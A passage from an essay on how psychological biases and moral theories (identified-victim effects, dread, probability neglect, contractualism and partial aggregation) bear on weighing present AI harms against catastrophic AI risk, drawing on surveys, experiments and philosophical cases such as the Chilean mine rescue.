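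Maier and colleagues could not rule out Lee and Feeley's 0.25%, and neither replication repeated the numbered-card experiment. The effect may well exist, but on average it is probably too small to explain much of the concern about present AI harms.

### Numbers and proportions

Small and Loewenstein list four possible reasons why people respond more strongly to an identified victim than to a statistical one. The identified victim is more vivid, is certain to suffer, and comes to our attention after the event, when it is easier to blame someone. She also makes up the whole of the group at risk. Earlier experiments had strongly supported only the last of these explanations. A disease that kills 100 people out of 100 seems a calamity, but 100 deaths spread across a country are much less disturbing.

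People also consider what proportion of those at risk would be saved. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Larger groups of victims can even receive less help than smaller ones, as they did in *Helping one or helping many?*, an analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people in total.

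These habits can make research on catastrophic risk look less valuable than it is. Cutting a 1% risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth sounds trivial next to a software fix that prevents 200 out of 250 deaths, though cutting the risk saves more lives in expectation. People who focus instead on the proportion who would die may overvalue the research, since extinction kills 100% of any group.

### Memory, dread and probability

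People tend to think an event is more common when they can easily recall examples of it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the argument that this habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and major catastrophes, because they have few examples to recall.

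Films can supply the missing examples of AI catastrophe. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) mentions *The Terminator*, in which a defence computer becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superhuman AI are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Many present harms are harder to dramatise. The American health-care algorithm, for example, harmed patients by giving them a lower score, and most of them never knew it.

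Dread is the fear of hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic. In rankings of 30 hazards that Slovic published in 1987, college students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings were close to estimates of yearly deaths. An AI takeover would have nearly all the features that cause dread, while an error at a benefits agency has few, so dread probably makes people worry more about catastrophe.

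Sunstein calls the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome is and overlook how likely it is "probability neglect." In an experiment he cites by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. If people feel the same way about an AI catastrophe, a 0.1% risk may frighten them almost as much as a 10% risk.

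People seem to require a high probability of human extinction before they would make preventing it society's top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in their first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In China the two medians were 15% and 40%.

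Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. In another, some spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Neither exercise changed how much priority people gave to preventing extinction over issues such as health care and education.

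These experiments did not vary the probability of extinction, so they don't test Sunstein's idea directly, but they suggest that people may not work out their priorities from probabilities and consequences. But putting health care first isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone might think extinction fairly likely but doubt that more money would do much to prevent it.

### How much worse than a near-extinction?

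Schubert and colleagues studied whether people judge extinction to be uniquely bad, a question that matters a great deal to longtermists. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most (83%) ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then asked this group whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Only 23% chose the second, the answer that implies extinction is uniquely bad.

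Other participants read different versions of the question, and Schubert and colleagues repeated the study in the United States:

| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
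| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. The zebra and sterility results support this, although the American sterility result was not statistically significant. The last version changes the facts as well as what people pay attention to, so neglect of the future does not fully explain the 77%.

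Someone who counts only people alive today should choose the first difference, so the basic result is not in itself evidence of an error. Half of the British participants still chose it after the reminder. In a separate sample of people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder.

Sympathy for the victims makes a disaster that humanity would survive seem almost as bad as extinction. It therefore weakens one argument for giving extinction special priority, but it does not make people indifferent to catastrophe.

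### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Like the critics of 2023, Jecker and colleagues argue that existential risk diverts attention from immediate harms. They think this happens because existential risk makes headlines, but they do not measure how much attention it diverts. They want people to take both kinds of risk seriously.

One worry could plausibly crowd out another. Loewenstein and Small (2007) conjectured that the huge donations after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami may have reduced giving after an earthquake in Pakistan some months later.

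Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- **February 2024:** 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes.
- **May 2024:** 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.
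- **June 2024:** 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, a second read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

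The headlines about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The changes were:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
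| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which critics of the extinction debate would predict, narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in June, and the June figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the June experiment included no Britons, so it leaves open whether the May result was partly due to them.

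Participants in June thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. They probably did not consider biased decisions as bad as the end of humanity. They may have responded to the severity of the harm without much attention to how many people it would affect, or a ten-point scale may be too short to record the difference.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes words the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" distract from present ones. But participants read the headlines only once, and even the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction.

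Rating harms also doesn't force people to choose between them, as legislators and funders must. Participants could give every harm a ten. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

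The actions of governments and funders after the open letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023 are more direct evidence, though harder to interpret. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential danger, and only one covered matters such as democracy and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

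The public and funders did not lose interest in present harms either. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after that spring. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

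These figures make a sudden collapse in support very unlikely. But support for work on present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction, because interest in AI as a whole was growing quickly. Foundations also take months to arrange a grant, so money promised in 2023 could reflect earlier priorities. Figures from 2023 cannot show whether the critics who still complained of distraction in 2026 were right. A better test would follow a fixed budget, such as one foundation's yearly spending on AI or the days a legislature sets aside for hearings.

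### Does a psychological cause discredit a judgement?

A trustee who learns that a photograph increased her concern for the accused families might decide to ignore that concern, but whether she should depends on how the photograph affected her. The order in which Small and Loewenstein's students drew a number had nothing to do with what the other person deserved, so it gave them no reason to be more generous. But a photograph might show the trustee something true about living in debt that a statistic leaves out.

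The trustee might value sparing a family at $20,000 before seeing the photograph and $100,000 after. Even if the photograph is irrelevant, she still has to work out which figure is better. Small and colleagues call the identifiable victim effect an inconsistency, because there is no correct amount to give. When they told people about the effect, gifts to the girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36 while gifts in response to statistics hardly changed, so donors became more consistent by giving less.

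Someone who overestimates deaths from tornadoes can correct the mistake by looking up the number, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. A trustee who suspects that *The Terminator* raised her estimate of the risk should go back to the arguments and evidence, since neither the film nor its influence on her is evidence about whether AI will try to take over.

Looking for psychological causes on only one side would also be unfair. Critics can blame dread and science fiction for the fear of extinction, and their opponents can attribute concern about present harms to familiar examples. The trustees could test themselves by imagining one child who dies in a catastrophe and reading about the Dutch scandal only as a statistic. If their preference reverses, it probably depended on how the harms were described.

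If it doesn't, they may hold a moral view that the calculation leaves out. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought relieving present suffering was more important than protecting humanity's future. Psychology may explain why people hold that view, but whether known victims have a stronger claim is a moral question.

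## Do identifiable victims have a stronger claim than unknown ones?

In August 2010 a gold and copper mine in northern Chile collapsed with 33 men inside. Hours later they began to climb an emergency ladder in a ventilation shaft, but it stopped a third of the way up because the owners had never finished it. *Poor safety standards led to Chilean mine disaster* (GlobalPost, 2010) quotes the mining minister as saying that the shaft stayed clear for 48 hours and that a complete ladder would have let them out. The men spent 69 days underground. *Chile's Mine Rescue* (Epatko, 2010) reports the president's estimate that the rescue cost $10 million to $20 million.

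Making the mine safe beforehand would probably have cost less. The Cámara de Diputados' inquiry report, *Informe de la Comisión de Minería y Energía*, quotes a magazine's figure of about $5 million, from one unnamed expert. The regulator had closed the mine after a rock burst killed a worker in January 2007. When it let the mine fully reopen in May 2008, it told the owners to put ladders in the shafts, but nobody made sure they did.

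Schelling described this pattern in 1968. The same essay introduced the value of a statistical life, according to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (2014). Schelling hoped to avoid the moral difficulty of pricing lives by thinking about risks instead. But a government that knows what it will pay to reduce a risk still has to decide whether a man trapped underground has a stronger claim than the unknown people that money would protect.

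The miners are a weaker example of misplaced priorities than they seem. The rescue cost $300,000 to $600,000 per man, which is cheap if a life is valued at $10 million. The $5 million for safety looks like a bargain partly because we now know which mine collapsed. The regulator closed 18 mines in the region after the accident, and if each had needed $5 million of work, the total would have been $90 million. That might still have been worth paying, because GlobalPost reported three earlier deaths at the company since 2004 and 182 injuries in 2006 alone.

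Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, describes a trapped miner who will die unless we rescue him. The money for the rescue could instead pay for safety measures that cut the risk of death by one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. Either option saves one life in expectation. Many people would rescue the trapped man. Others think the two options are equally good because, as Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler wrote in a dispute over HIV treatment that Żuradzki describes, "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved".

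### What could we say to each person?

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the rescue in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) using ex ante contractualism, which compares people's prospects one person at a time. Rüger explains the view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths |
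|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg paralysed | 0 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whom we can already name die | 1,000 |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. To see why, suppose that for one child, Ann, a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0.

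- Vaccine 1: 8.
- Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

If we cared only about Ann, we would give her vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so Frick breaks the large choice down into a million small ones, each with the same answer. We could say even to the children who die that we did what was best for them on the evidence we had. Hare (2016) argues similarly in *Should we wish well to all?* that many dealings with individuals can add up to one dealing with a group.

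We could not say this to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is sure to fail, even though vaccine 3 leads to the same expected number of deaths as vaccine 2. Nor could we say it to the trapped miner. Leaving him cuts his chance of survival from nearly certain to zero, while rescuing him lowers each of the other miners' chances by only one percentage point.

### Is it worse to concentrate a risk?

A simpler argument is that it is unfair to leave all the danger on one person when several could share it. Żuradzki discusses a case in which Alice and one of four other women will die without help. We can save either Alice or whichever of the four is in danger, without ever learning who she is. Saving Alice leaves each of the other four with a 25% risk of death, while saving the unknown woman leaves Alice with a 100% risk.

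Sharing the risk doesn't make the death less bad, and three of the four women will turn out to have lost nothing. The risk may also be shared only in the sense that we don't know who the victim is. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes such a case, which comes from Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of Americans, and the government has two ways to stop it. The first will cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose a leg. The second will release dust over 40 million Californians. The dust will kill exactly one of them, who has an unusual gene, but nobody knows who that is.

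Each Californian's risk of dying is 1 in 40 million, about as small as the risks people take when they cross a road. Bob is certain to lose his leg unless we help him. If we compare prospects person by person, Bob has the strongest claim, so we should let somebody die to save his leg, which most people would find wrong.

### When a name changes the answer

Rüger objects that Frick's method can give opposite answers when only our knowledge changes. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, so a shot at it will kill her. The other 25 boxes will stop a bullet, but the glass will crack and permanently disfigure the person inside, lowering the value of that person's life from 10 to 9.5. We have to choose between one shot at Zeta's box and one shot at each of the others. A contractualist should spare Zeta, because no one else stands to lose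 nearly as much.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, so each one's prospects are:

- One shot at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62.
- A shot at each strong box: 25/26 × 9.5 + 1/26 × 10 ≈ 9.52.

As far as anyone can tell, killing the person in the weak box is now in everybody's interest, and under Frick's method we should do it. But it is hard to believe that a coat of paint could make the killing right. The economics paper *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes a related effect. Learning how a risk varies between people doesn't change their total expected wellbeing, but it can change how much they would pay to reduce the risk, and so the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

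Rüger concludes that contractualists should look at outcomes instead of prospects. Steuwer keeps prospects but counts the complaint of "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". She exists, and the dust is certain to kill her, so her claim is stronger than Bob's even though we don't know her name. The same reasoning applies to the hostage in the weak box, whether or not anyone can see inside.

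But Steuwer still treats some unknown victims differently. In another of Otsuka's cases, a giant, truly random roulette wheel will drop a ball on one Californian. Since nobody is doomed in advance, Steuwer would let the wheel spin, while Otsuka would still take Bob's leg. In a third case, each Californian faces a separate gun with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. Anyone who judges by outcomes has to decide how much a merely likely death should count.

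In practice we can rarely tell these cases apart. A false match by face-recognition software may depend on photographs already in a police database or on who happens to walk past a camera tomorrow, and that difference seems a poor basis for deciding whom to protect.

### A rule that leaves everyone worse off

Always rescuing the identified victim can be bad for all the people who might become one. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 miners get trapped every year and will die without a rescue. The company can afford safety work that keeps six of the ten from getting trapped, or rescues that save three of them, but not both.

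- Safety work: four deaths a year, a risk of 0.4% for each miner.
- Rescues: seven deaths a year, a risk of 0.7% for each miner.

In January, every miner has better prospects if the company spends the money on safety. But if a man is trapped in March before the company has spent it, his claim is stronger than anyone else's, so the money goes to rescuing him. A company that makes this choice every time will never pay for the safety work.

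Frick's answer is what he calls the decomposition test. We divide a policy into steps and check whether we could justify each one to everybody when we take it. Zameska (2025) notes in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that only the risks people face at that moment matter, regardless of how they were distributed earlier. A rule against rescues fails the test at the step where somebody has to leave a man underground.

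The answer is consistent, but in this example it leads to three extra deaths a year. If the miners had all agreed in January to spend the money on safety, they could reasonably complain that breaking the agreement for one man puts the rest in greater danger.

### Why a first chance might matter more than a last one

In his own argument, which doesn't rely on contractualism, Stefánsson suggests that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more when the chance is low. This would explain why it seems right to toss a coin when two patients need the same kidney. Going from no chance to a 50% chance does more moral good than going from 50% to certainty, so it is better to give both patients a chance than to give one the kidney outright.

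He doesn't need an exact formula, but one helps show how much priority the trapped miner might get. Suppose the moral value of a chance of survival is its square root. Raising the trapped miner's chance from 0 to 1 is worth 1. Raising another miner's chance from 98% to 99% is worth about 0.005, or about 0.5 for 100 miners. The rescue is therefore about twice as good as the safety measures, but the safety measures would be better if they saved more than about two lives in expectation.

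This view is more moderate than Frick's, since large enough numbers can outweigh the identified victim. Stefánsson also says that the value of a chance might rise again close to certain survival, and that other moral reasons can override it. He thinks the argument probably extends to severe illness and paralysis but doubts that it covers chances of wellbeing in general. It may therefore do little to strengthen the claim of a family that has lost its benefits.

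The answer also depends on what a "chance" is. If chances only measure our evidence, then learning who is in danger can make a situation morally worse without harming anyone, and we might have a reason not to find out. Stefánsson would prefer objective chances, but then he has to explain what those are if the collapse of a mine is already determined.

### A person or an empty box

Zameska compares two ways of risking a death. In one, you point a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once. In the other, you destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box.

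If somebody is in the box, you could justify either choice, because you can spare only one of two people and their claims are equal. If the box is empty, you could not justify choosing the revolver to the person in front of it, because you would have risked a life to protect nobody. So destroying the box is the only choice you could justify in both situations. Contractualism is about what we owe to actual people, and Zameska thinks this gives priority to a standpoint (a position from which someone could object) that we know somebody occupies.

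The argument works best as a way to break ties. If the box were 99% likely to contain a person and the revolver had only a 1% chance of firing, destroying the box would be absurd. The argument also doesn't favor victims whose names we know. We know that someone in California has the fatal gene, so that standpoint belongs to a real person even if we never find out who it is.

### Can we wrong someone we cannot name?

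Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, observes that some wrongs have a particular victim, as when I ignore your distress call. Leaving a trapped miner underground would likewise wrong him. One might think a government that neglects inspections does something bad but wrongs nobody in particular.

Thirteen years after the mine collapse, however, Chile's Supreme Court upheld an award of about $48,000 each to 31 of the miners, as *Chile’s Supreme Court awards $1.4 million to 31 of the 33 miners* reports. It held that two state agencies had failed to inspect the mine properly, and that the mine would not have been allowed to operate if they had. The agencies therefore had a duty to these men before anyone could have known who would be underground that day.

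### The man already arrested and the next one

Suppose police have arrested a man because face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph, and he is still in a cell. We know who he is, he is certain to lose more if nobody helps, and a lawyer could probably get him out. Frick's reasoning supports helping him before spending the same money on slightly reducing other people's risk. It also supports helping any of the Dutch families still fighting the tax office. Someone whose ordeal ended last year is no longer in danger, so the argument for helping them has to be about repairing the harm.

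Frick's approach helps less there. If face recognition makes everybody in a city safer on balance, the police could tell the man that using it was in his interest too. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why society owes compensation to people harmed by a risky practice it was right to allow.

Nobody knows whom the police software will next mistake for a criminal, or who would die in a future catastrophe. If the trustees are choosing between better testing of the software and research on catastrophic risk, they therefore cannot favour the testing because its beneficiaries are known. Zameska's argument doesn't distinguish between these two groups either. The people in the police database exist, and so do those whom an AI catastrophe would kill if it came soon, so both groups are like the person facing the revolver. Future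 generations are more like the box, which may be empty. The argument therefore counts against giving full weight to people who may never live, but not against protecting those alive now.

Stefánsson's view could even favour the research. If Irving is right that everyone has about a 50% chance of being killed by AI, then under the square-root formula each extra percentage point in a person's chance of survival is worth about 40% more than to someone whose chance is already 99%.

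Frick's method can still favour preventing a present kind of harm, but for a different reason. Suppose 5 million families claim a benefit, and the foundation's $5 million would spare 500 of them a false accusation. Each family's risk falls by 1 in 10,000. On the earlier assumption that $1 billion of research removes one ten-thousandth of a 10% risk of extinction, $5 million would lower each American's risk of death by 1 in 20 million. Take a trustee who values a life at $10 million and sparing a family at $100,000:

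- By expected value: $170 million for the research, $50 million for the families.
- By the strongest individual claim: 50 cents for each American, $10 for each family.

The second comparison favors the families only because fewer people share the benefit. If any of 130 million households could be falsely accused, each household's claim would be worth about 38 cents and the comparison would favor the research, although the money would still spare 500 families.

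## Can many small risks outweigh a few grave injuries?

Research was the better use of the trustees' $5 million when they added up everyone's benefits, but helping the accused families was better when they compared people's claims one at a time. The first method relies on aggregation, which means adding up different people's claims so that many smaller ones can outweigh a larger one. Expected value always aggregates, but many philosophers think some claims should never be added together.

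### The late train

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a driverless train heading for a man lying unconscious on the track. A bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, but this will make all the passengers late. She should clearly pull it, however many passengers there are. Yet if we may add their delays together, enough passengers would make it right to let the man die. Curran is willing to grant that the delays could add up to a worse outcome than the death, but denies that this would make it right to leave him there.

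One reason is what philosophers, following John Rawls, call the separateness of persons. If a million passengers are each ten minutes late, they lose 19 years between them, but no passenger loses more than ten minutes, while the man loses the rest of his life. It also seems disrespectful to him to treat ten minutes of somebody's time as a reason to let him die.

The philosopher John Taurek rejected aggregation altogether. In his best-known case, described in Moreno (2022), *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, you have enough medicine to save either David, who needs all of it, or five people who need a fifth each. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but Taurek thought there was nobody for whom five survivors were better than one. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe would toss a coin to give all six a 50% chance of surviving.

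This is hard to accept when the numbers are large. Moreno replies that people could agree in advance to save the larger group. If none of the six yet knew how much medicine they would need, the agreement would raise each person's chance of survival from 50% to 83%. But we can't make such an agreement with future generations, because we already know we are not among them.

Partial aggregation is a compromise. On this view, claims may be added up only if each is serious enough compared with the claim it competes against. Ten people facing paralysis in all four limbs can together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing a headache can. Francis sets out the most popular version, by Alex Voorhoeve, which works roughly like this:

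1. Measure each person's claim by how much that person stands to lose.
2. Set aside any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. Add up the claims that remain and satisfy the larger total.

Voorhoeve designed his rule for harms that are certain. To apply it to AI catastrophe, we have to decide whether a tiny risk of death is more like a grave harm, such as paralysis, or a minor one, such as a headache.

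### Ten patients or 100 million people

In Curran's main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation to the research would halve that risk.

- Research: 100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 50 expected lives saved.
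- Treatment: about 10.

Curran argues that anyone who is sceptical about aggregation should nevertheless choose the patients, whether they judge the options ex ante or ex post.

Ex ante, each patient's chance of survival rises from almost nothing to almost 100%, while that of each member of the public rises by one in two million. If we compare people one at a time, each patient has a much stronger claim than any member of the public. Under partial aggregation, we first have to decide whether claims as small as the public's count at all.

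Curran answers this with her "sacrifice test", which builds on Voorhoeve's account. We may care more about our own lives than about other people's, but only up to a point. Your claim counts against a stranger's only if you would be allowed to let the stranger suffer their loss rather than bear yours. You would not be allowed to let someone die to spare yourself a headache, for example. Curran then imagines that Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road. If he crosses, a car he can't see might kill him, but the chance is tiny and he would still be wrong to stay where he is. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test, so the claims of the 100 million do not count.

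The research looks more promising if we judge it ex post, by who would actually die. If the 100 million people faced independent risks, the donation would almost certainly save somebody, and probably about 50 people. Arthur could then tell the patients that he let them die to save a larger number. But the risks are not independent, because an AI catastrophe of this kind would kill either everyone in the country or nobody.

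- **Separate risks:** the research is practically certain to save at least one person.
- **One shared risk:** it has a 1 in 2 million chance of saving anyone, and would then save all 100 million.

When the risk is shared, the research does not save 50 people in any outcome. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost sure that nobody will die because of his choice. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death but discounts each to one two-millionth of its full strength, which makes them as weak as they were ex ante.

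### Does it matter that the deaths would come together?

Moreno thinks it matters whether people's risks are linked. Suppose we can lower the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 1,000 people, either passengers on a ship that may sink or patients whose risks are independent. The chance of saving anyone is 0.1% for the passengers and 63% for the patients, and Moreno considers this difference a reason to help the patients.

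For any one passenger or patient, however, the benefit is identical. Francis argues that the spread of the risk therefore can't decide whether a person's claim counts. The argument returns to Ted, who faces certain death, and the lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers:

1. We should save the 800. So a 1-in-10,000 risk of death must be serious enough to count against Ted's certain death.
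2. Whether one person's claim counts cannot depend on how many others have the same claim.
3. The risk would therefore still count if only one New Yorker faced it, or if all eight million would die together or not at all.
4. Once the claims count, we can add them up.

By this reasoning, Arthur should fund the research, because the claims of the 100 million add up to 50 deaths against ten.

Someone who judges ex ante could reject the first step and save Ted. Steuwer, who would let the random roulette wheel spin, thinks that choice is defensible, but letting 800 people die to save one counts heavily against a theory. Someone who judges ex post can accept the first step and reject the second. On this view, it matters whether we can expect to save somebody, which depends on how the risks are spread. Francis replies that this gives up the best reason for refusing to add the train delays together.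 If a New Yorker's claim can become stronger because others share it, it is hard to explain why a late passenger's claim cannot.

Curran raises a difficult case against her own view in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them, but the same money could cure one man, Donald, who will otherwise die. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet her argument favours Donald, which she admits is "a hard bullet" to bite.

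She suggests that a government could justify a programme of such projects ex post, because it could expect to save some city eventually. If every project removed a separate 0.05% risk, the government would need about 1,400 projects for a 50% chance of saving a city, and about 4,600 for a 90% chance. Each project would leave a patient like Donald untreated. Partial aggregation would make the programme easier to justify, since a 70% chance of saving many people could count against a certain death. But Curran points out that the government could then justify a useless project by attaching it to a programme that works.

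She doubts that this helps research on catastrophic risk, because no practical number of projects would make success nearly certain. She also thinks the uncertainty has a different source. Engineers know how to protect a city from an eruption, and an eruption becomes more likely over a longer period. When we try to shape the far future, we don't know whether our work will have any effect, and considering a longer period doesn't make an effect more likely. Much AI safety research has the same weakness, though a safeguard that reliably stopped dangerous AI systems would be more like protecting the city.

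The deaths from AI may also be less closely connected than those in Arthur's case. The Delphi study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, so several catastrophes could happen separately. Research that made many smaller disasters less likely would have a better chance of saving somebody than research that only made extinction less likely.

### A claim that counts without excluding others

Curran considers another way to defend the research. We could treat every possible death as serious enough to count, and only then discount it for its probability. She rejects this using the example of a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would shorten many people's journeys, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If we first treated that possible death as a death, the passengers' convenience would not count against it, and we could never allow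 the route.

Francis avoids this problem by measuring claims in two ways. The severity of the possible harm determines whether a claim counts. The expected loss determines how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can exclude weaker claims. The islander's tiny risk of death is added to the total, but it doesn't exclude the passengers' saved time. Likewise, each New Yorker's claim counts against a certain death as one ten-thousandth of a death.

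Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine. If there are enough Texans, Francis would prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. This is awkward, because nobody who accepts partial aggregation would make that choice if we knew which Californian would die.

Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution from making the systems kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year, as estimated from the industry's share of the world economy. It isn't obvious that we should stop making them. If the factories instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill a few known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. It may really be stronger, but the example may also show only that people don't think about deaths from pollution when they choose a film.

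### How large a risk may one refuse?

The sacrifice test gives a clear answer for Harry because his risk is so small. If he had a 1 in 100 chance of being killed on the road, many people would admire him for crossing but would not think he had to. The test must therefore have a threshold between these two risks, above which claims count.

For scale, Francis cites a rate of roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States. The table compares this rate with some of the earlier estimates, again assuming that $1 billion of research removes one ten-thousandth of a 10% risk of extinction.

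| Measure | Fall in each person's risk of death | Car trips with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's $5 million of research | 1 in 20 million | Half a trip |
| Arthur's donation | 1 in 2 million | 5 |
| $1 billion of research | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious estimate | 1 in 1,800 | About 5,600 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, preferred estimate | 1 in 360 | About 28,000 |
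| Halving a 50% risk | 1 in 4 | 2.5 million |

Nobody could refuse to make five car trips to save a child, and perhaps nobody could refuse to make 100. But 28,000 trips is about 25 years of driving three times a day, and it is much less clear that we must accept all that risk at once for a stranger. Partial aggregation could therefore exclude people's claims to the foundation's grant but count their claims to the government's package. Once hundreds of millions of claims count, they easily outweigh ten deaths.

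Someone who rejects aggregation completely would put the patients first in every row. Even halving a 50% risk raises each person's chance of survival by only 25 percentage points, which is less than a dying patient gains from the treatment. Few people would want a government to cure one patient instead of halving everyone's risk of being killed by AI.

Curran anticipates the objection that real catastrophic risks may be much larger than one in a million. She replies that what matters is how much the risk is reduced, not how large it was initially. If Arthur's country faced a 10% risk and his donation lowered it by the same five in ten million, nobody's claim would be much stronger. She allows that people in such danger might deserve some extra weight because they are so badly off.

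She is right about this, but she attributes the small reductions to our inability to reliably control the very far future, which does not apply to a catastrophe that might happen by 2030. The foundation's grant does little for each person because it is a small amount of money and the research may not work. A large government measure would not be limited by a small budget and might not have the same risk of failure. Moreno likewise accepts that people who reject aggregation can support work to prevent extinction if it is likely enough to succeed.

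The answer then depends on how we divide the spending, as it does with the rule of ignoring very small probabilities. One $5 million grant may lower people's risk by too little to count, though 80,000 such grants would lower it by enough. A trustee could judge the foundation's grant as part of a larger effort, but the same reasoning would also justify funding a useless project.

The sacrifice test has a further weakness. Harry can save the child by himself, but the 100 million can save the patients only if they all give up their claims. If we divide the credit for saving the ten patients equally among them, each person accepts a risk of five in ten million for a one-in-ten-million share in saving a life. Harry would surely not have to cross if he were five times as likely to die as to save the child. Curran could answer that each patient would lose a whole life, not a ten-millionth of one.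 That is true, but the test was meant to explain why the small claims don't count, and this answer works only if we already accept that we must compare people one at a time.

### Malaria nets and medical software

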